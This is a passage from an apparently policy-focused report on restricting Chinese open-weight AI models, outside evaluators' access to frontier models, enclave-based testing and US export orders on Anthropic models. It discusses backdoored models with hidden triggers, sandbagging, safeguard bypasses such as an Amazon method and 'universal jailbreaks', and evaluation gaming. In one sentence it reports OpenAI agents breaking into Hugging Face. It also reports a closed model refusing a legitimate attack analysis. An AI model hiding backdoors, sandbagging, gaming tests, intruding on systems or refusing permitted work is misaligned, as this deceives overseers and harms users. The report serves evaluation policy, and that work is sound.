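Hosts are a practical target because the large ones are few and well known. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, released with open weights in July 2026, also requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement before commercial use. Commerce could prohibit that transaction by forbidding American cloud companies to sign. A retailer that downloads K3 for its own staff may not need such an agreement, so the prohibition might not reach it.

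The Entity List, which Commerce also controls, has less direct effect on users. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company. Commerce listed Z.ai in January 2025 under its older name, Zhipu, yet Americans can still download its models, and the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them. This contradicts Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which reports that listing Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips, and may also deter customers who worry that sharing code with the company would count as an export.

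The Trump administration has considered going further. In 2025, according to Axios, the Commerce Department weighed adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these plans.

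Pressure to restrict Chinese developers returned in 2026. In April, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a House committee report that recommended the Commerce Department consider blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post that relies on unnamed sources, said that the government had declined to blacklist DeepSeek. Axios reported in July that support for a ban was growing again after Kimi K3 appeared, although one of its sources expected most of the effect to come from procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure. Anysphere's talk of phasing out Chinese models suggests that such pressure can succeed without a ban.

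### Removing DeepSeek from federal systems

A government has the most control over what its own agencies buy and run. On 24 July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. It made the order public on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built using "DeepSeek implementations". DHS acted under a 2018 supply-chain security law, following a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body. The order doesn't cover national security systems, which fall under separate authorities.

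Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period ended on 22 September if counted from the signature, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. The agencies already had the order, but a small software supplier might not have known about it in time to ask its federal customer to request an exception.

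Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. It said that DeepSeek stores data in China, that prompts typed by federal employees could end up there, and that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in the company's iPhone app. None of this applies to a copy of the weights on an American server. DHS added that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", but the research cited for this in IBTimes UK's account is about the app. The department also warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful output, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. This warning could apply to downloaded weights, but also to models from any country.

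An agency can easily find DeepSeek's app on its network, but finding a supplier's product that runs on an unlabelled DeepSeek model is much harder. DHS advised agencies to watch for unusual outbound traffic while they remove the products, but a model on the supplier's American servers may send nothing to China. The order also covers only one developer, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi and still comply, unless another rule stopped it. In June 2025, members of both parties proposed a much wider measure, the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar agencies from using AI made by companies linked to China and other adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.

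### What the House committees recommend

In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made 12 recommendations. They recommend extending the federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek and barring Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work. They also recommend removing the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stopping organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them, according to Yeni Şafak. Congress has not enacted any of the recommendations.

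To find the models, the committees propose a standard for recording a model's origins and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components inside a product. Software companies already use similar lists to check whether a program contains a library with a known flaw. With such a list, a buyer of Composer 2 would have known from the start that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5. But the list would be only as reliable as the company that wrote it, and a seller determined to hide a model's origin could also remove the more obvious technical traces.

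The committees compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace that equipment. The comparison is right about detection, since a renamed model is harder to find than a radio on a mast. It is less convincing about the difficulty of replacement, because DoorDash estimates that replacing an embedded model would take six months at most.

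As Yeni Şafak notes, the report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. Uren thinks the greater danger is that American developers cannot compete on price, and he considers the recommendation to support American open-weight models the best of the twelve. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says he expects companies and utilities to ignore security whenever a cheaper product is available. If he is right, government warnings will change little until they have a cheap alternative or face a binding rule.

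### Why a ban cannot recall downloaded weights

An open-weight model is harder to recall than a car. A car maker knows which cars have the faulty part and can write to their owners, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has the files and cannot switch off the copies. To enforce a ban on possession, officials would have to find each copy, which might have been renamed, and prove that it was the banned model.

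A ban would still change behaviour. Airbnb and DoorDash would probably comply because they have lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, but an extortion gang would not. The House committees describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. An American or Korean ban on Chinese models would not have taken that model away from the attacker.

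The usefulness of a ban therefore depends on the danger. A ban on commercial use protects most of the companies that could be harmed by a hidden flaw in a model. But it does very little to stop criminals from using the model to attack others once the weights are publicly available, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool.

American law may also limit a ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that prohibiting freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. He and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security consider procurement rules and published security findings more workable than a ban.

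### Restricting Chinese models or regulating all models

Two articles on the law and policy site Just Security propose opposing responses to Kimi K3. Both reject an immediate ban and recommend that the government test Chinese models. They differ on what should follow from the tests and whether a model's country of origin should count against it.

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes that the United States publish test results for Chinese models, develop standards from them, and then use the ICTS programme to restrict particular models, developers or uses. Its author, a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. A restriction based on tests would also be more likely to survive a court challenge.

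The author argues that a Chinese model can be unsafe even on American hardware, because local hosting keeps data away from China but leaves the model's own flaws in place. As evidence, the author cites a finding by the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

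Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the US market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later tests found a new flaw. The article describes treating only Chinese open models as too dangerous as "using safety concerns as a smokescreen for protectionism". It also gives an example of what companies could lose under a ban. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused to help the company analyse the attack because its safeguards misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers.

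*Test, Standardize, Restrict* partly answers the charge of protectionism, because its standards would apply to American models too. Its author expects no Chinese model to come close to passing. But in one of the article's two precedents, Commerce banned Kaspersky because of the law the company was subject to, not because of test results. If Commerce treated Moonshot the same way, Kimi K3 could pass every test and still lose access to American hosts, whereas passing would be enough under the rival proposal.

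The case for acting on jurisdiction alone is strong for a developer's own app or API. China could order DeepSeek to hand over prompts or change the model at any time, and no prior test could rule that out. The case is weaker for downloaded weights, which China cannot alter. Any interference must already be in the file, where testers might find it, although the House committees are right that ordinary evaluations could miss it.

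The two articles also differ on what to measure. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts a model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions as a risk, along with its vulnerability to hijacking and to attempts to get past its safeguards. The other article leaves ideology out. A rule that kept a model off the market for its political statements would probably be the hardest kind to defend against a First Amendment challenge, and also the kind Beijing could most easily dismiss as politically motivated.

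Some of the pressure for restrictions comes from a different complaint, that Chinese developers distil American models. White House official Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denies. *Regulate, Don't Ban* treats this as an intellectual property dispute and proposes sending it to the International Trade Commission (ITC), which can exclude infringing imports. That remedy may not work for downloaded models, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's authority covers material things, not data sent electronically.

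A rule requiring testing before market entry is also hard to enforce when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights. Moonshot did not need American permission to launch Kimi K3 on 16 July or to publish the weights 11 days later. If it had ignored a US testing rule, regulators could have kept the model off American cloud services and out of government contracts, but Americans could still have downloaded it. A developer that is content to give its weights away therefore has very little reason to submit its model for testing unless it also wants those cloud and government customers.

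## What evaluators need to see, and how they get it

The conclusions evaluators can draw from a safety test depend on how much they can see, and a foreign developer usually decides that. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, it gave every government's testers a complete copy of the model, though not its training records or the filters on Moonshot's servers. Testers of GPT or Claude rarely get the weights, even in the United States.

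In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to test it. They warn that too little access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous capability, and sometimes to overstate one because they could not repeat a test.

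### From a customer's view to the weights

An evaluator with only the public API can test the model and its filters only together. She can find out whether the current product will help with a dangerous request. If it doesn't, she often can't tell whether the model lacked the ability, had learned to refuse or was blocked by a filter. Limits on the number of requests may also leave her with too few answers for a reliable result.

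With more access, she can separate these explanations. The developer can switch off the system-level safeguards for her account and supply a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. By running the same tasks with and without each safeguard, she can measure the model's underlying ability and how much each safeguard reduces performance. Access to the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, also helps because it can show whether the model reasoned its way to a refusal or got stuck.

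Even then, she learns only how the model responds to the prompts she thought of. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training data, could have given the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. She could send a million ordinary prompts without triggering it. Charnock and colleagues say that testing from the outside has not reliably found backdoors.

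Some developers also let evaluators see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, so measurement takes far fewer requests. Suppose a model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question 30 per cent of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers would still have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points after asking 100 times. With the probabilities, she could read off the 30 per cent from a single request.

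Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on her own data. She can test how easily a criminal could remove the model's refusals, and she may bring out abilities that prompts alone did not. This access is most important for models that users can also fine-tune, including every open-weight model.

An evaluator who has the weights, or an interface that exposes the same internals, can examine the model's calculations as it answers. She can use them to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or to look for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Charnock and colleagues found this kind of access the most useful for uncovering hidden behaviour in open models. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

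The weights don't show how the model came to be the way it is, so an evaluator also needs the developer's records. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. The drawing is weaker evidence of reasoning if the training data contained many similar drawings. An evaluator has the same difficulty with a good answer about a dangerous virus. If the model is repeating a published text, the answer adds little to what a criminal could already find, but if the model worked the answer out, it may be able to do the same for a virus nobody has written about.

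The developer's own test results are also useful, even in a very reduced form. OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit evaluator, only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. METR could infer that it had probably not missed something OpenAI already knew, although it had to take OpenAI's word for it.

An evaluator also needs to know that the model she tested is the one people will use. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the cars detected an emissions test and reduced emissions until it was over. A developer that hosts its own model usually knows when a test is happening, so it could give the evaluator a different version without needing software to detect the test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers label each version with an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.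 For downloaded weights, a cryptographic hash can identify the version.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as requiring, at minimum, API access with the safeguards off, plus basic information about the training and the safeguards. They count fine-tuning and token probabilities as the state of the art, and full access to the model's internals as going beyond it. A developer could argue for a narrower interpretation.

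### Foreign open-weight models and foreign closed models

Evaluators of a foreign open-weight model and a foreign closed one lack almost opposite things.

| What the evaluator wants to do | Foreign open-weight model | Foreign closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees |
| Run it without system-level safeguards | Yes, on her own computers | Only by consent or legal order |
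| Fine-tune it as she likes | Yes | Only by consent or legal order |
| Examine the weights | Yes | Only by consent or legal order |
| See records of training and internal tests | Only what the developer publishes or a law compels | Only by consent or legal order |
| Test the filters on the developer's own service | As a customer, unless the developer helps | As a customer, unless the developer helps |

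CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and needed no agreement with DeepSeek to do so. If CAISI runs the files on its own machines, DeepSeek cannot watch the test or give CAISI a different version. But the result applies only to those files. DeepSeek's app might run a different version behind filters that CAISI has never inspected, so the app could be safer or less safe than the test suggests.

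Evaluators can also learn little about the company from the model's files. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that isolated tests of a model can't establish whether a developer is managing its risks. They want auditors to see governance records, interview staff, and check how the company protects its weights and uses its models internally. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and an auditor at the highest could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, even with a willing developer. An evaluator who has only downloaded a Chinese model can't check any of the company's practices, however thoroughly she tests the model.

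An evaluator's findings about a downloaded model may stay current for longer than an audit of a hosted system. The downloaded file doesn't change, although people may find new ways to use it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a hosted system can be out of date within days, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it.

Access to a closed model usually depends on the developer's goodwill, and American companies have cooperated readily with British testers. Microsoft announced partnerships with both CAISI and UK AISI in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). The two institutes have also jointly tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies gave the institutes several versions of their filters, with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses.

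The European Commission had much less success getting access in the spring of 2026, although the EU, unlike Britain, had an AI law. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. By then, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, though UK AISI had already tested it. A spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for access.

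Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away from any voluntary arrangement without consequences. British testers depend on developers' goodwill as much as the Commission did in May. That goodwill may be harder to get from Chinese developers, since all of CAISI's announced agreements are with American or American-owned companies.

### What the EU can demand under Article 92

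Since August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has let the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models without relying on goodwill alone. The Office may check whether a provider is meeting its obligations if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. For a model with systemic risk, it may also investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the panel has 60 experts. Mätzler writes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

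The article mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The Commission spelled out what this covers in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may ask for everything the provider's employees can see. It can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, so a provider can't meet the demand with an interface too slow for testing. It can also order the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do.

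The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The provider may object to an expert but has no veto. The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluation, in which outside experts work inside a company for an extended period with the access of an employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 and listed questions including how long such experts should stay and when a company may redact their findings.

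Suppose a Chinese developer with no European office sells a closed model to Europeans through its API, and the model has systemic risk. The AI Office would probably first request information through the developer's EU representative. It could then open a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards, which Article 92 allows but doesn't require. If it still wanted to examine the model, it would consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The Commission would then issue a decision stating what access it wanted, why and by when.

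The representative could receive that decision but almost certainly couldn't carry it out, because someone at the company's headquarters would have to give access to the system. The Commission cannot send officials into a data centre in Hangzhou. If the company refused, the Commission could fine it or restrict its sales in the EU. In an urgent case, it could also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there was a risk of serious damage and the company appeared to have broken the Act. Even a company that wanted to keep its European customers might be unable to comply if its home government forbade it to hand the model over.

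The Article 92 power adds less for a Chinese open-weight model, because the AI Office can download the weights. The office would still need information about the training, which it would request under Article 91, and access to the safeguards on the developer's hosted version. The developer may not have a representative in Europe to receive the request. Article 92 is therefore most useful for closed models from companies with a large European business. For now, these companies are mainly the American developers that already let some governments test their models.

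### What developers and evaluators want to hide

Bucknall and colleagues describe a conflict between evaluators and developers that remains even when both want the test to happen. Let P_M be the information the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap (P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅), there is a privacy problem. The problem is mutual if there is also an overlap between P_E, the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M, the information the owner requires. In that case, neither side can solve it simply by sharing its information with the other.

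The owner's most valuable secret is usually the weights, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Smaller disclosures can also harm the owner. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture. An evaluator who tests several companies' models might also accidentally carry ideas between them.

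A developer has more reason to worry when the evaluator is a foreign government. Intelligence agencies are interested in hacking tools, and a helpful-only model that is good at finding software flaws could be one. A friendly government might promise to use the model only for testing, but the developer would have no way to check.

Even if a government is honest, a hostile one could steal the model from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a scale from the research organisation RAND with five levels of security for model weights. At the third level, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but only the higher levels are meant to withstand leading state hackers. According to Belfield, no AI company had reached the third level as of September 2024. Every government that received a copy would be another target and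 would need the same protection. When a journalist asked in May 2026 how the Commission would keep such access secure, its spokesperson said only that it would take the necessary precautions.

These risks are a reason for the Commission not to use its new powers in full. Bucknall and colleagues warned in 2025 that a badly designed legal duty could give evaluators too much power over developers and seriously weaken the security of the models. The Commission must limit its demands to what suits the evaluation's purpose, and a demand for the weights would be hard to justify if testers could do the same work on the developer's servers.

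Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model may answer from memory, and its score no longer shows what it can do. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on the test without making it any safer.

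The questions in a serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain information that helps people build one. They may also show which attacks a government fears most. If CAISI sent such questions to a closed Chinese model through its public API, the developer would receive them as readable text on its servers.

Some developers promise certain customers not to keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify such a promise. The Commission's order to disable logging has the same weakness, since the Commission would need to inspect the servers to know whether the developer had obeyed. Partly for this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions on OpenAI's o3, accepting that it might leak, and held back their fully private set.

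Secrecy also has drawbacks for the evaluator. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. Outsiders also can't criticise a bad test they have never seen. Bucknall and colleagues respond that a developer can help without seeing the questions, by giving evaluators more access and information. To address the quality of tests, they suggest that an independent body accredit evaluators.

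A neutral third party could receive both the model and the questions, run the test and report the result. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, includes this option. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and it would have to be secure enough to hold the weights. British and American testers might agree on one, but it is hard to think of an organisation that both a Chinese developer and the US government would trust with their secrets. The proposal's other option replaces the third party with a machine.

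### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one to run a test without showing each other the weights or the questions:

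1. The two sides agree on the test, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. That side can switch the machine off but has no other special privilege.
2. The processor computes a hash of each layer of software in the enclave and signs the list with a secret key, which comes from numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature.
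3. Each side compares the list with the software it expects. If that software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can rebuild it and confirm what it does.
4. The developer can supply a mock model, so that the evaluator can write and try out her code without touching the real one.
5. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends her questions, both over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
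6. Each side reviews the code the other wants to run. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

The code review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. A developer might not want a foreign government to see how it runs its model efficiently, but the evaluator needs to know that the code won't copy her questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic on tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator knows the hidden code can't leak her questions, even though she can't see what it calculates.

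Both sides must still trust the chip maker not to misuse its keys or collude with the cloud company. They must also trust the lowest layer of the processor's software, which its manufacturer keeps secret.

### The pilots and CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this kind of test, tried an early version with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic supplied the model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and UK AISI supplied questions from a public biology dataset, so neither was secret. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the test took less than two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues report that the sample was only five rows of data. The evaluators could also see the model's architecture, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The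 developer of a closed model would probably want to hide that.

A test in 2026 used real confidential weights and questions. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, into an enclave on its own cloud service. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. The questions covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and other hazards, and no model had processed them before.

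In a second pilot, Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Google, the model's American developer, did not share the weights, and the pilot was designed to keep it from seeing the prompts. This is the closest example so far of what a government needs to test a foreign closed model.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Gemini relied on some proprietary Google code that would have taken too much work to rewrite, so the evaluators could not inspect everything that ran. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Nobody outside Google could fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, and a Google service signed and checked the proof of what was running. Because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave, the evaluators still had to trust Google on points where the enclave should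 have made trust unnecessary. Everyone who wrote the paper came from an organisation that took part, so an independent attempt to break the system would be valuable.

The pilot model fitted on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many working together, and Trask and colleagues name support for such models as the next step. They cite a computing overhead of less than 5 per cent and say most of the delay came from legal agreements and code review. Such delays could become a serious obstacle for tests more complicated than a list of questions. An evaluator trying to get past a model's safeguards changes her approach after each failure, and both sides might have to approve each new piece of code.

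The US government has begun to work on the method too. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a research agreement that CAISI and OpenMined signed on 27 March 2026. They will use PySyft, the OpenMined software behind the pilots, to study how to test AI systems when the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, and mentions tests of how AI affects productivity as well as security. The announcement doesn't name any developer or model, or mention foreign ones.

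A Chinese developer would have particular reason to distrust an enclave like the one in the pilots, because it ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. The guarantee depends on the chip makers and the cloud company not colluding, and all of them are subject to American law, so the developer would have to consider whether the American government could order them to collude. If the test ran on Chinese chips in a Chinese cloud, CAISI would have the same worry about the Chinese government. The problem seldom arises while Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their leading models, because evaluators can test those on their own computers without showing anyone the questions.

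## When the home government controls who may use or test a model

A developer that is willing to let foreign evaluators test its model may still have to refuse because its own government objects. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, and in September the White House reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers. China's Ministry of Commerce has talked with the country's leading developers about limiting overseas access to their models.

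### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

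On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to notify a single company that it now needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends these letters to American chip exporters about particular customers in China, and does not publish them. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

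Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which obtained the letter, reported that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason (cited in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*).

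Neither ground fits the order easily. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, Commerce had told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the order covered Britons and Canadians as well as Russians.

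An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The case matters to evaluators because Commerce can stop foreigners from testing an American model even through its API if remote access counts as an export.

### The flaw behind the order, and how the order ended

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, Chinese intelligence officers could have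 got the same help from a Chinese model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI, the US government, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would unlock a wide range of hacking tasks. The order's reported terms then covered UK AISI's British testers because they were foreigners.

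Commerce eased the order in two steps. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Fortune reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

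Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them. It made no comparable offer to foreign governments in that announcement.

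Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. Although the company no longer needed a licence, it said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

### What allied governments and customers lost

The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption from the June order. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington saw "zero chance" of one, a phrase from a single unnamed source in The Telegraph. Officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for all countries together, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. They did so with Fable 5, so Britain seems not to have regained access any earlier than other countries, despite its close intelligence relationship with the United States.

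Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order took it away days later. The Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) says the European Commission had already gained access to the company's latest models. Either way, European testers had little time to use it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

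The Commission's power to demand access under Article 92 did not exist until August, so it could not have helped in June. It would be of limited use against a similar American order now. A developer caught between the two would risk either penalties under American export law or a European fine. Most American developers would probably obey the American order, because their headquarters, staff and models are in the United States. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but an export ban would already have done that.

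Foreign customers and American companies both lost Fable 5 without warning. The order also showed how hard it is to apply a nationality rule inside a business. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company's internal tools may call a model automatically whenever an employee uses them. Under export law, giving a foreign employee in Texas access to controlled technology can count as an export, even if nothing leaves the country. An American company would therefore have to find every tool that used the restricted model and check who used each one.

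Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that security teams needed AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The same argument is the strongest objection to cutting off allies. A hospital in Lyon may run the same software as one in Boston, and a flaw that French engineers find and report can be repaired in both places.

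### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still suspended, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

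A day later, OpenAI confirmed that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and said it had told the government who they were. The company expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

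Unlike the order to Anthropic, the request had no reported legal force and kept out most Americans as well as foreigners. The result for a foreign evaluator could still be much the same, because she could test GPT-5.6 before its general release only if she was among the partners OpenAI had disclosed to Washington. The administration has since made such arrangements more formal through a scheme called Gold Eagle. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes the scheme as closer to a gate on releases than to the voluntary early access President Trump had requested in an executive order on 2 June.

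### British testers lose access and regain it

UK AISI had long had better access to American models than any other foreign government body known to have tested them. In April, it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had released only to Glasswing members.

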